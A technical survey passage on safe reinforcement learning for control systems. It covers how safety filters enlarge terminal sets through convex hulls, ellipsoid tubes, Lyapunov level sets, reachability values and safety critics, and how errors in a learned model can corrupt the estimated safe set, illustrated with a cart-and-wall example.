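Suppose the filter has found plans from two visited states x and y. Averaging these plans step by step gives a plan that starts halfway between x and y. The averaged plan obeys the dynamics because they are linear, and it satisfies the constraints and ends in the terminal set because both are convex. The same holds for any weighted average of plans, so a plan exists from every state in the convex hull of the visited states.

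The new terminal set is the union of the hull and the old terminal set. If this union is not convex, the proof does not cover enlarging it again. Once the hull has grown to contain the old set, the union equals the hull, which is convex, so the filter can repeat the procedure.

When there are disturbances, a hull of visited states may not be invariant, because a different disturbance could have moved the machine from a visited state to one outside the hull. The filter may then find no new plan and have to follow its last one. Wabersich and Zeilinger give a variant that adds planned states instead of measured ones. Each planned state leads to the next state in its plan, and the last one lies in the old terminal set. Adding the tube's cross-section around the hull allows for the disturbances. With this variant, the filter's problem remains solvable at every step.

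Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the method on the mass on a spring, with the horizon reduced from 20 to 10 steps. The terminal set began as the tube's cross-section around the equilibrium, and after 115 steps it covered a significant part of the state space. The hull also explicitly describes a region that the filter otherwise defines only through its solver. They suggest telling the learner where the boundary lies, so that it does not keep triggering the filter's corrections there.

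### What a growing set does for a short horizon

We return to the long track, where the cart starts from rest 50 units from the wall and the learner always proposes a full push. The filter's horizon is still N = 3. The first terminal set contains only states at rest, and after each run we add to it the hull of all states visited so far.

| Run | Highest speed in the terminal set | Speed limit for the cart | Steps to reach the wall |
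|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 27 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 15 |

On the second run, the plan's last two steps only have to slow the cart to speed 2, so it may travel at speed 4. Each run raises the speed limit by N − 1, as long as the track is long enough. By the third run, the cart is as fast as it would be with a driver who knows the whole safe set. With the original terminal set, the filter would need a horizon of 7 to allow the same speed.

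These hulls are safe because the cart is linear and the filter's model is exact.

### Disturbances and unmeasured states

A recorded run shows what happened under one sequence of disturbances. If the cart stopped exactly at the wall, a slightly different disturbance might have pushed it past. *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (2019) therefore adds every state the controlled system could have reached during a run, not just those it did reach. The convex hull of these states over all runs is robustly invariant under a suitable controller, again because the system is linear.

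*Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019) starts from stored states and adds the states that the system could reach from them within a given number of steps. It also defines a safe policy for the enlarged set.

These methods need a model and measurements of the full state. *From Raw Data to Safety* (Bajelani and van Heusden, 2024) constructs the set from recorded inputs and outputs alone. It assumes that the system is linear, but its matrices, number of state variables and input delay are all unknown.

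Their filter uses a window of recent inputs and outputs instead of the state. For the cart, the last two positions and the last two pushes are enough to calculate its current position and speed. The filter predicts what happens next using a theorem by Jan Willems and colleagues. Under this theorem, every possible trajectory of a given length is a weighted sum of stretches of one recorded experiment, provided the input in that experiment varied enough. The filter can therefore plan by choosing weights, without first estimating A and B.

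The terminal set starts as a known equilibrium and grows into a convex hull of windows. In the online version, the filter adds a measured window at every step of a run. In the offline version, it adds windows from its planned trajectories and starts new plans from points on those trajectories, so the set can grow from a single batch of data while the machine is idle.

Bajelani and van Heusden prove that the online filter can always find a new plan if it found the first one. They describe each hull as invariant, which is not quite true of the newest window, because its successor joins the hull one step later. The filter can still extend its plan, because by then the successors of all the windows in the previous hull have joined the set.

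The simulation used a system with two state variables, a one-step delay and a horizon of 6. With only the equilibrium as the terminal set, the filter corrected the learner more than necessary. With the online version, the output reached its permitted limits by time 50. The offline version eventually produced the same set. In a further test, using a longer window than necessary did not change the behaviour, so the designer does not need to know the exact delay. However, longer windows add dimensions to the hull and make it harder to compute with. Both the theory and the tests assume measurements without noise.

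### Why the hull can fail in a nonlinear system

Gronauer and colleagues use the same kind of hull with neural-network models, in a method they call X-MPSC. At each epoch, the estimated safe set is

S̃ = conv { x_t : the filter found a plan at x_t },

where conv denotes the convex hull. The terminal set is a hull from an earlier epoch, a delay intended to limit model exploitation. But the networks and the simulated robots are nonlinear, so the average of two plans is generally not a plan, and the proof for linear systems no longer applies.

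A system with one state variable and no actions is enough to show what can go wrong:

x' = x + max(0, 3 − 6|x|), with the constraint |x| ≤ 2.

At −1 and at 1, the second term is zero, so the system stays where it is and both states are safe. Their hull includes the midpoint 0, from which the system jumps to 3 and breaks the constraint. The system also breaks the constraint from every other state between −1/7 and 1/5. If the terminal set is the hull, a planner may accept a plan that ends at 0, and the system would then break the constraint one step later.

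More data would not correct this error. Even if a learner recorded every safe state, the hull would still contain the unsafe states in the middle, because adding points never shrinks a hull. The example also does not depend on a faulty model, since both recorded states really are safe.

If the safe set is convex, the convex hull of states that really are safe lies inside it, even under nonlinear dynamics, because any mixture of states from a convex set is also in that set. The hull is then an inner approximation, which may leave out safe states but contains no unsafe ones. Gronauer and colleagues assume that the terminal set lies inside the safe set, and they appear to assume that both sets are convex.

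However, they call their hull an "outer approximation" of the safe set, which would mean that it contains every safe state and usually some others. Those others would be unsafe, and a terminal set that included any of them would violate their assumption. The hull can therefore be an outer approximation and meet the assumption only if it equals the safe set. In practice it may be neither an inner nor an outer approximation, because it leaves out safe states that the learner has not reached and may include unsafe states between those it has. It is, though, an outer approximation of the recorded states, since it contains all of them.

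The hull also takes a lot of computation in many dimensions, so Gronauer and colleagues limit it to two state variables, such as position and velocity. Their simulated drone has 12 state variables. If the two chosen were height and vertical speed, a plan could end with the drone at an acceptable height and speed but still spinning quickly.

### Adding whole tubes

The Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filter, or UPSi, also uses neural networks, but in theory it does not need a hull. Frauenknecht and colleagues start from controllable sets. Let T_j be the terminal set in episode j, where an episode is one run up to the next reset, and let K_n(T_j) be its n-step controllable set. They define the next terminal set as

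T_{j+1} = T_j ∪ K_1(T_j) ∪ … ∪ K_N(T_j).

Here the system must be able to reach T_j whatever the disturbances, and UPSi also requires the model to be accurate along the way.

These sets are hard to compute for a neural network, but each successful plan provides a part of them. The plan's tube is a sequence of ellipsoids that ends inside T_j. From any state in the ellipsoid at step n, the planned actions and feedback take the system into the next ellipsoid, and into T_j after N − n steps. This means the whole ellipsoid lies in K_{N−n}(T_j), so UPSi can add every ellipsoid in the tube to the terminal set.

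UPSi does not add the space between tubes, so small tubes around −1 and 1 would leave the false midpoint, 0, outside the terminal set. A plan also adds states that the system never visits. On the short track, the cart's plan at (3, 2) was to coast once and brake twice. This plan would add (7, 1) and (8, 0), although the cart never passed through either.

The union depends on old plans remaining valid when the model changes. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that each new model estimates the disturbances at least as tightly as the last one without underestimating them. They also assume that the region where the model is accurate never shrinks. Retraining a neural network guarantees neither, since a better fit to new data can make predictions worse elsewhere.

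#### What the program does instead

A union of thousands of ellipsoids has no simple formula that a solver can use as a constraint, so Frauenknecht and colleagues return to a convex set in their experiments. They store only the starting states of successful plans and remove doubtful states in three ways.

- They remove plans that needed too much *slack*. Their solver may break a constraint at a high penalty, and the slack is the amount by which it does so.
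- They remove states recorded shortly before an episode was cut short, for instance because the system broke a constraint.
- They remove outliers, which are states unusually far from their ten nearest neighbours.

They then build a convex hull for the pendulum and the cart-pole task, in which a cart balances a pole. For the drone they use an ellipsoid based on the spread of the data, scaled to contain 70 per cent of a Gaussian distribution. They acknowledge that the approximation gives up theoretical rigour and that a person has to check whether it is cautious enough.

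Removing outliers matters because one wrong state can add a large region to a hull. If the unsafe state (8, 3) were mistakenly added to a record containing (7, 2), the hull would also contain (7.5, 2.5), from which the cart would reach 12 even under full braking. But none of the three checks solves the midpoint problem. If half the samples lay near −1 and half near 1, every sample would have close neighbours and a valid plan, yet the hull would still contain 0 and the ellipsoid would be centred there.

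### Who controls the system in the added region?

Enlarging the terminal set does not improve the original backup controller. Suppose the cart's backup controller is the half-strength brake. It can stop the cart in time from (4, 2), but not from (7, 2), which the first filtered run on the short track added to the set. From (7, 2), the cart needs 5 units to stop and would hit the wall.

The plan that the filter found at (7, 2) can stop the cart in time by braking fully twice. Stored plans can also replace the backup controller in later rounds. A state added in one round has a plan into the previous terminal set, whose states have plans into the one before that, and so on back to the first set, where the backup controller works. After j rounds with horizon N, returning to the first set takes at most jN steps.

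For this chain to work, the learner must store each plan's actions and feedback as well as its states. The real system must stay inside each tube, so the error bounds must be correct and the system must not have changed since the filter made the plan. The current state must also belong to a stored tube. In a linear system, the controller can mix plans to cover the states between tubes, but in a nonlinear system no plan covers those states.

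Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that UPSi can always find a next plan, but their proof does not construct such a chain. They assume there is a controller that keeps the system inside each enlarged terminal set and prevents the tube from growing beyond a fixed size. Their assumption about the initial controller provides an invariant set only at the start.

The practical version cannot rely on the chain, because its convex set includes states without a stored plan. Its plans also contain no feedback to correct deviations. Frauenknecht and colleagues note that the original controller may fail in parts of the enlarged set, so they leave it out of the fallback procedure. When the filter finds no plan, the system follows the remaining actions of the last successful plan. If no actions remain, or if the first attempt to plan fails, the system carries out the learner's action unchecked. In Wabersich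 and Zeilinger's original procedure, the controller for the terminal set takes over in both cases.

The last step of the fallback is therefore the least protected. It should rarely be needed, because UPSi found no plan in only 0.04 per cent of training steps on the pendulum, 0.75 per cent on the cart-pole task and 0.42 per cent on the drone. Once the filter has found a plan, it must also fail to find a new one N times in a row before an unchecked action is applied, and N was between 9 and 15 in these tasks. But failures can cluster, since a system that has drifted into a region where the filter finds no plan may stay there for several steps.

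X-MPSC leaves the same question open. Gronauer and colleagues define the safe set as the states from which a backup controller can keep the system within its constraints, and they assume that the terminal set always lies inside it. If the backup controller is the one that collected the first data, the terminal set can never grow beyond the region that controller already handles. If it can be any suitable controller, the assumption allows more growth, but the algorithm does not construct that controller. On the cart-pole task, where the upright pole falls without constant correction, they report that enlarging the set quickly leads to states from which the learner cannot yet stabilise the pole.

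## How can a learned function mark the boundary of the safe set?

A learner can describe a set with a function that gives every state a number, instead of collecting states. A state belongs to the set if its number reaches some threshold. For the cart, one such function is V = 10 − s, where s is the point at which the cart would stop under full braking. The cart is safe exactly when V ≥ 0.

A set described this way need not be convex. In the one-variable system whose hull wrongly included the midpoint, a function can exclude the midpoint by being positive at −1 and 1 and negative at 0. But the learner has to find the function without knowing the dynamics, and if the function is wrong, the learner may treat an unsafe state as safe.

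### Lyapunov functions

A *Lyapunov function* W is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else. Suppose a controller π lowers it at every step from every state in the region where W(x) ≤ c, apart from the target itself:

W(f(x, π(x))) < W(x).

This region is a *level set* of W. It is invariant, like the ellipsoids xᵀPx ≤ 1 that can serve as a first terminal set. If the dynamics are also continuous, the system converges to the target.

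Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, check the decrease condition for a system whose dynamics they know only in part. A Gaussian process predicts the next state μ with an error of at most βσ. If W changes by at most L_W per unit of distance, its value at the true next state is at most

U(x) = W(μ) + L_W βσ.

No computer can check this bound at infinitely many states, so they check it on a grid in which every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. To cover the states in between, they demand a larger decrease at the grid points:

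U(x) < W(x) − Lτ, with L = L_W + L_W L_f (1 + L_π).

The first term of L limits how much W(x) can change between a grid point and its neighbours. The second limits the change in W at the next state, which depends on the current state both directly and through the controller's action. L_f and L_π are *Lipschitz constants*, or limits on how fast the dynamics and the controller's action can change.

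For example, suppose a controller halves the state at each step, so x' = x/2, and let W be |x|. Then L is 1.5, and a grid with τ = 0.02 requires an extra decrease of 0.03. At x = 2, W should fall by 1, so the check succeeds if the model's error bound is below 0.97. At x = 0.05, W falls by only 0.025, so the check fails even with a perfect model. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with a policy known to be stable near the target and taking the decrease there as given.

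#### Growing the level set

The estimated safe set is the largest level set in which every grid point passes. As measurements reduce σ, more grid points pass and c can rise. However, a single failing point stops the set from growing in any direction, because W fixes the set's shape. The learner can also switch to a policy that lowers W from more states.

To collect data, the learner picks the state and action in the level set about which the model is least certain, provided that even the worst predicted next state stays in the set. The exploratory action is allowed to raise W because the current policy can bring the system back from anywhere in the set. The policy therefore serves as a backup controller for the whole enlarged region, whereas a hull of visited states does not provide one.

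Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, every estimated set lies inside the region that its policy stabilises. They also prove that after finitely many measurements the learner has explored at least as far as an idealised learner that predicts the next value of W to within a small error throughout its safe set. Both results assume that the unknown part of the dynamics is smooth enough for the Gaussian process. The second result compares learners that use the same W, so a different function might certify a larger region.

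The implemented program gives up the exploration guarantee. It improves a neural-network policy by gradient descent and only then searches for the largest level set that passes. For W it uses the policy's estimated future cost, a natural candidate because future cost usually falls as the system approaches the target. A poor choice of W makes the set smaller but not unsafe, because the grid points still have to pass.

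They tested the program on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The prior model was linear, with too low a mass and no friction, so the initial policy stabilised only a small region. After 50 measurements, the estimated region was much larger and still lay inside the true one. Control had improved considerably, and the pendulum had never fallen. However, the experiment fixed β at 2 because the theoretical value is conservative. With β = 2, the error bound holds with high probability at each state separately, but the theorem requires it to hold with high probability at all states simultaneously.

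The grid is the main obstacle to using the method on larger systems. With 100 points per variable, the pendulum's two state variables need 10,000 points, while a drone with 12 would need 10²⁴. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest spacing the grid points closely only where necessary, and point out that the check can be slow because the machine can keep running the last verified policy in the meantime.

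### Reachability values

Safety does not require a system to approach a target. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a method from control theory, therefore asks only how close the system must come to breaking a constraint. Let g(x) be the constraint margin, which is positive inside the constraint set and negative outside it. The value of a state is the worst future margin under the best control:

V(x) = max over controls of min over t ≥ 0 of g(x_t).

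The safe set contains the states with V(x) ≥ 0. For the cart, g is 10 − p and the best control is full braking, so V is the 10 − s we started with, except when the cart rolls away from the wall, where V is 10 − p.

A state's value follows from the values of the states it can lead to:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

At (0, 3) the margin is 10. Full braking leads to a state with value 4, coasting to one with value 1, and a full push to one with value −3. The value of (0, 3) is therefore 4.

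A safety filter can use these values without planning. It lets the learner act freely while V is above a small threshold ε, and applies the action with the highest value once V falls below it. The threshold must exceed the most that one action can lower V. For the cart, a full push lowers V by 2v + 1, which is 7 at speed 3, so a filter with a threshold of 1 would let the learner push at (0, 3) and crash. The filter can avoid this by checking the value after the proposed action, but that requires a model or a function that also takes the action as an input.

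#### What discounting does to the boundary

It is difficult to learn V directly from this equation, because it has more than one solution. If no margin is below −100, a function that is −100 everywhere also satisfies it, and a learner that started with this guess would never correct it. *λ-Reachability* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which Fisac and colleagues introduced:

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

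The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and acts as the probability that the run continues after each step. With this discounting, each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so only one solution remains. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that *temporal-difference learning* can then converge to this solution by moving each state's estimated value towards the one computed from the next state.

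However, the discounted value is too high because it mixes in the current margin, which is never lower than the worst future one. From (0, 5) the cart cannot avoid the wall, and the true value is −5. With γ = 0.9 the equation gives −1.8, still negative, but with γ = 0.8 it gives +0.8, so the state wrongly counts as safe. The error shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

The error goes the other way in *reach-avoid* problems, where the system must also reach a target set. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the discounted set in these problems lies inside the true set for every γ. Planning into a terminal set corresponds to a reach-avoid problem, so discounting alone does not make such a set unsafe.

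### Recomputing the value as the model improves

Computing V exactly requires a grid over the states and a model of the dynamics. In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Shih, Meier and Rai put the practical limit at about five state variables and cite a calculation with four that took three days. This is too slow for a robot to repeat each time it updates its model of its dynamics.

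Before the robot starts, reinforcement learning in a simulator trains a safety policy that takes as inputs the state and the uncertain physical parameters, such as the mass at the end of an arm. During operation, the robot keeps a set of plausible parameter values. At each step, it simulates the safety policy from the current state for T steps under each value and records the smallest margin across all simulations. If this margin is at least ε, the learner may choose any action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over. The robot then uses the observed transition to narrow the set of plausible values.

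Shih and colleagues prove that the smallest simulated margin never exceeds the true T-step value if the set of possible parameter values is finite and contains the true one. A badly trained policy lowers the estimate, because the simulation shows what that policy would do. The guarantee does not hold for continuous parameters, because the program can only sample them. The simulations also need not end in a terminal set, so a good result rules out a collision only for T steps.

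In their tests, the learner took random actions whenever the filter allowed. In the quadrotor runs from difficult starting states, it pushed downwards instead. They compared the method with a safe set based on a fixed, inaccurate parameter value. The table gives the percentage of 200 runs from difficult starting states that avoided a collision, under the larger of two levels of uncertainty.

| Simulated system | State variables | Fixed value | Updated values |
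|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link arm | 4 | 85% | 99.5% |
| Three-link arm | 6 | 27.5% | 39.5% |
| Three-link arm with damping | 6 | 64.5% | 87% |
| Quadrotor | 8 | 85% | 95% |

The two methods differed by at most five percentage points from random starting states. Updating took 0.1 to 0.25 seconds per step, so the method handles more variables than a grid can. But the undamped three-link arm still collided in most of the difficult runs. Shih and colleagues attribute the better result with damping to a safety policy that is easier to learn, which suggests that the policy was the weak point. Simulating a policy can show that it will hit an obstacle but can't produce a better policy.

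Updating also makes the robot less cautious. In a test with a simulated car, the initial estimate was safe but made the car turn away from an obstacle so early that it missed its goal. With updates, the car reached the goal.

### Building the value from recorded trajectories

Shih and colleagues' method requires equations of motion with only a few unknown parameters. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (Choi, Strong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the equations with recorded data and a Lipschitz constant.

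They work in continuous time, where f(x, u) is the rate at which the state changes. If q is the gradient of V, the value changes at the rate qᵀf(x, u). The *Hamiltonian* is the highest rate that any action can achieve:

H(x, q) = max over u of qᵀf(x, u).

This is the only place where the dynamics enter the calculation of V, so a lower bound on H is enough to get a lower bound on V. Each data point i consists of a state x_i, an action u_i and the measured rate of change y_i. At another state x, the same action produces a rate of change that differs from y_i by at most L‖x − x_i‖, where L is the Lipschitz constant. The *data-driven Hamiltonian* assumes the worst difference for each data point and then picks the best point:

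Ĥ(x, q) = max over i of [ qᵀy_i − L‖x − x_i‖‖q‖ ].

Suppose q has length 1, L is 2, and a recorded action raised V at a rate of 3. Half a unit away, the same action raises V at a rate of at least 2. At a distance of 1.5, the guaranteed rate is zero, so the action might not raise V there.

Since Ĥ never exceeds H, the computed value never exceeds the true one, and the estimated safe set lies inside the true set. The proof assumes the worst rate of change that the data allow at every moment, and the true dynamics can be no worse. The calculation also yields a controller, which applies the recorded action that attains the maximum, so every state in the estimated set has an action for returning to safety.

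#### Expanding the set through safe experiments

The method starts from a terminal set that a backup controller keeps invariant, and searches in rounds for states that can reach that set without violating any constraint. Each round has four steps.

1. Choose starting states near the boundary of the current set, where new data can enlarge it most.
2. Run experiments. Inside the terminal set, the backup controller acts. Outside it, an exploration policy acts freely while the computed value is at least ε, and the controller from the data takes over below that.
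3. Add the new data and recompute the value.
4. Discard data points that the calculation never used.

Choi and colleagues prove that no experiment breaks a constraint, whatever the exploration policy does. The proof assumes a valid Lipschitz constant, exact measurements of the rate of change, and no disturbances. It also assumes that the controller can take over as soon as the value reaches the threshold, but a real controller acts only at fixed intervals.

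They tested the method on a simulation of the XV-15, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to change from hovering to forward flight. The three state variables were airspeed, climb angle and rotor tilt. The constraints limited the climb angle to 15 degrees in either direction and set a minimum airspeed for each tilt. After 20 rounds the estimated set covered 51.6 per cent of the true set's volume. It had stayed inside the true set in every round, and all the experiments were safe.

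The 43,000 data points amount to about seven minutes of flight, and the last step kept only 4,294 of them. The computation took around 40 minutes per round on a graphics card, or about 13 hours in total. The limits on how fast the dynamics can vary came from existing flight data for the same aircraft, which the developers of a new aircraft would not have. In tests on random two-variable systems, looser limits or fewer data points made the estimated set smaller but kept it inside the true one. If the limits were too tight, the proof would no longer hold.

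### Safety critics that follow the reward

A *safety critic* is a function, usually a neural network, trained on experience to estimate a reachability value. It needs no grid, so it can handle robots with many state variables. Most safety critics estimate the value that the safest policy could achieve, and a filter uses this estimate to correct a separate policy that pursues the reward.

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy for both purposes. Their safety critic Q_safe estimates the worst future margin under the current policy, and a second function, the joint value Q, uses this estimate as a cap on the expected return. Without the disturbances that the paper also includes, the equation is

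Q(x, u) = (1 − γ) min{ r, K g(x) } + γ min{ r + E[max over u' of Q(x', u')], K Q_safe(x, u) }.

Here r is the nonnegative reward, x' is the next state, and K is a scaling factor. If an action leads to a violation, its safety value and the cap are both negative. The policy then ranks any safe action above the unsafe one, however large the unsafe action's reward.

K must be large, or the cap also cuts the returns of safe actions. The theory requires K to be at least (2 − γ)R/((1 − γ)δ), where R is the largest reward and δ is the smallest safety value that a safe policy can have anywhere in the safe set. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and δ = 0.01, K must be at least 10,100. For the cart, δ is zero because standing at the wall is allowed, so no finite K is large enough. In such cases the learned policy may lose some return, though under a further condition the loss disappears as K grows.

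#### What the theorems cover

Rao and colleagues prove that, for systems with finitely many states and actions, the method converges to the highest return any safe policy can achieve. The safety critic must learn faster than the joint value and must recognise unsafe actions by a fixed margin. Learning must also approach a set of value functions whose policies are all safe. Once the idealised learning process enters that set, it never leaves.

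That invariant set contains value functions, not states of the machine, so the theorem does not guarantee that a robot won't crash while it learns. Rao and colleagues state that safety during training would also require a safe starting policy and a safe way to explore, and that they assume neither.

The theory was tested on a system like the cart with a wall on either side, using a table of 60,379 states. With K = 20,000, the joint policy matched the best safe policy exactly. With K = 10,000, its average return fell short by 0.54, compared with 0.45 for an ordinary filter with an exact safety value. With K = 1,000, the shortfall was 5.6. None of these policies broke a constraint.

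For larger systems they used neural networks, to which the convergence proof does not apply. They tested the trained policies on 11 simulated tasks, mostly with walking robots, while an adversary pushed the robot. Across 1,500 test runs per task, the policies averaged at most 0.03 violations per run. An ordinary filter with a separately learned critic averaged 0.35 violations per run on its worst task and earned less reward on ten of the 11 tasks. They chose K by trial, using values between 200 and 1,200, because higher values can make training unstable. They also raised the safety critic's discount factor from 0.85 to 0.99 during training, so its estimates were most optimistic early in training, when the policy was least competent.

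#### Growth towards reward

Rao and colleagues expect the critic's safe set to grow first in the direction of high reward, because the critic evaluates the policy that pursues the reward. They show this on only one task, in which a cart balances a pole within 0.8 metres of the centre and earns reward for moving to the right. The estimated set expanded towards the right-hand limit before it spread to the rest of the safe set. This order of growth would suit a learner with little time for experiments, but no theorem establishes it.

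### How do functions compare with sets of points?

| Estimated safe set | State variables in tests | What the designer must supply | What makes the set too small | What can make it unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull of visited states | Hull over 2, on robots with up to 12 | A backup controller and data from its runs | Few visited states | A true safe set that is not convex |
| Lyapunov level set | 2 | A stabilising policy, error bounds and Lipschitz constants | A poorly chosen function | Error bounds that are too narrow |
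| Simulated safety policy | 3 to 8 | Equations with a few unknown parameters | A poor safety policy | A true parameter outside the plausible set |
| Data-driven Hamiltonian | 2 and 3 | An invariant terminal set and a Lipschitz constant | Sparse data | A Lipschitz constant that is too low |
| Learned safety critic | Up to walking robots | A margin for every constraint and many training runs | Values that are too low | Values that are too high |

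A learner can use the Lipschitz constant to avoid the midpoint error. In the one-variable example, the system stays still at −1 and 1, and the distance it moves in one step changes by at most 6 per unit of position. From these two states, the learner can conclude only that the system moves by at most 6 at the midpoint, which could take it far outside the constraints. The learner would therefore leave the midpoint out of the safe set until it had closer data, while a hull would include it immediately.

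A hull is easier to use in a planner than a learned function V, because requiring the last state z_N to lie in the hull gives linear conditions. The condition V(z_N) ≥ 0 is generally nonlinear, and a solver may miss plans that satisfy it.

Errors in a learned value can also spread. Suppose a critic wrongly gives the cart's state (7, 3) a value of 2, although the cart cannot stop from there before reaching 13. Full braking leads from (3, 4) to (7, 3), so the next update also gives (3, 4) a value of 2. The update after that gives (−2, 5) the same value, and all three states now look safe. Taking the maximum over actions makes this worse because it tends to select the next state that the critic overestimates most. Simulating the braking policy from (−2, 5) with an accurate model would reveal the error, because the simulated cart would cross the wall on its fourth step.

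## How does a faulty model corrupt the safe set, and does delaying updates help?

Simulating a braking policy reveals a false value only if the simulation's model is accurate. A predictive safety filter that plans with a learned model has no independent check, because it uses the same model to find a plan and to check whether the plan is safe. If the model's predictions are too optimistic, the filter approves a plan that fails on the real machine. The learner then records the state as having a safe plan.

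This is a case of *model exploitation*, because the plan is safe only in the model. Exploitation is worse than ordinary model error because the search tends to select plans that the errors make look safe. Suppose that no plan from some state is really safe, but the model wrongly approves 2 per cent of plans. A single plan picked at random would almost certainly be rejected, but a planner that tries 100 unrelated plans has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes. The plans a real solver tries resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but a wider search still finds more false approvals.

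### Exploitation in model-based reinforcement learning

The problem is well known from policies trained inside a learned model. *World Models* (2018) compares such policies to video-game players who exploit glitches to get unlimited lives. A policy can do well in the model and fail in the real environment, usually because it visits states far from the training data. To make exploitation harder, the paper uses a model that predicts a distribution of possible next states instead of a single one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) connects the problem to *distribution shift*, where the model learns from states one policy visited but the planner uses it at states a different policy would visit.

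*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let J(π) be a policy's real expected return and Ĵ(π) the return that the model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

An optimiser that relies on the model then picks π′, the worse policy. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the learner can choose from a large set of policies. If the set includes every policy, even those that change over time, exploitation is ruled out only if the model ranks all policies exactly as reality does, or if all policies earn the same return as each other, either in the model or in reality. The paper also derives a horizon within which a relaxed condition, with tolerance ε, rules out exploitation.

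This definition concerns how policies rank by reward, but a model can rank policies correctly and still predict that a plan is safe when it would cause a crash. Suppose the cart's reward depends only on how soon it reaches the wall. Braking late may earn more than braking early both in the model and in reality, even if the late-braking cart stops at the wall in the model and runs past it in reality. A safety filter requires comparing the constraints a plan satisfies in the model with those it satisfies on the machine.

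In ordinary model-based learning, exploiting a model's errors tends to lead to their correction. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) describes the usual cycle, in which the robot exploits an error in the model, collects real data where the model was wrong, and retrains it. A safe learner can't rely on this cycle, because the data that would correct a dangerous error may come from a crash.

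Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, observe that policies exploit model errors mostly where data are scarce. They distinguish pessimism, which keeps the learner away from those regions, from repairing the model, which gives the learner better information about them. Their method repairs the model without new experiments by asking people which of two imagined trajectories looks more realistic. In a simulated maze, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent. This might suit a robot that cannot safely collect the missing data, but people notice an object passing through a wall more easily than a brake that is half as strong as predicted.

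### How one wrong plan enlarges the safe set

X-MPSC, the method by Gronauer and colleagues, estimates the safe set as the hull of all states labelled *feasible*. A state gets this label if the filter found a plan starting from that state. The label depends only on the model's predictions because the filter assigns it before the machine carries out the plan. The filter plans again at the next step, so the machine may never carry out the original plan.

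Suppose the cart's brake is worn, so that full braking reduces the speed by only ½ per step. The learned model predicts a reduction of 1, but it is correct about pushing and coasting. The run begins like the earlier one on the short track, with N = 3, a terminal set of states at rest and a learner that always proposes a full push. Two pushes take the cart from rest at 0 to (1, 2), and it then coasts through (3, 2) and (5, 2) to (7, 2). From there, the filter finds a plan to brake twice and stop at 10, so the learner labels (7, 2) feasible.

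From (7, 2), the real cart moves to (9, 1.5) and then to position 10.5, past the wall. It could still have stopped from (5, 2), so (7, 2) is the only one of the six feasible labels that is wrong.

A wrong label can also arise without a crash. If a time limit ends the run at (7, 2), the cart has not braked yet, so the data contain nothing that would correct the model. The learner then adds the hull of the labelled states to its terminal set and starts again. When the cart reaches (1, 2), the filter accepts a full push, because the model predicts that the push leads to (3, 3) and that the cart can then brake through (6, 2) to (8, 1), which lies inside the new hull. With the old terminal set, the filter would have refused the push, because a cart at speed 3 cannot stop in two steps.

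From (3, 3), even full braking takes the real cart to 6, 8.5 and then 10.5, which is past the wall. But the filter finds a plan there too, so the learner labels (3, 3) feasible and the hull grows again. The error is now more serious, because a cart braking from (3, 3) would need 3.5 units of room beyond the wall to stop, compared with 2 units from (7, 2). Each time the hull grows, the filter can accept riskier plans, and it still checks them with the same faulty model.

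This loop also makes a short horizon less effective at limiting model error. *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion* (2022) notes that model errors accumulate as predictions reach further ahead, which is why many methods predict only a few steps. But once the terminal set has grown k times, a plan may end at a state that is safe only if an earlier plan works, and so on back to the first set. Judging a state safe can then depend on about kN further predicted steps, although the filter never plans more than N steps at once.

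### The training loop of X-MPSC

To prevent such exploitation, Gronauer and colleagues delay each update of the terminal set by δ epochs. Epoch j proceeds as follows.

1. The learner trains its policy and its ensemble of neural networks on all the data so far.
2. It computes the estimated safe set S̃_j from every state labelled feasible, but uses the older estimate S̃_{j−δ} as the terminal set.
3. At each time step, the filter checks the policy's action and falls back on its last successful plan if it finds no new one.
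4. The learner stores the state, the action, the next state and the label.

Until S̃_{j−δ} exists, the hull of the starting states serves as the terminal set.

In this loop, the filter plans with the ensemble, and the policy trains on short trajectories that the ensemble generates. Gronauer and colleagues chose this design partly because one ensemble can do both jobs, but it means that the policy and the filter share the ensemble's errors. If the ensemble overestimates the cart's brake, the policy learns to brake too late, and the filter allows it. Real data made up only a tenth of the policy's training data on three of their four tasks, and all of it on the drone task.

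#### What a delay of 20 epochs means

On the cart-pole task, which ran for 50 epochs, Gronauer and colleagues tried only δ = 20. The learner computes S̃_j before it collects the data of epoch j, so S̃_j uses data only up to epoch j − 1.

| Epoch | Terminal set | Latest data it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | Starting set | Initial recordings |
| 21 | S̃_1 | Initial recordings |
| 22 | S̃_2 | Epoch 1 |
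| 43 | S̃_23 | Epoch 22 |
| 50 | S̃_30 | Epoch 29 |

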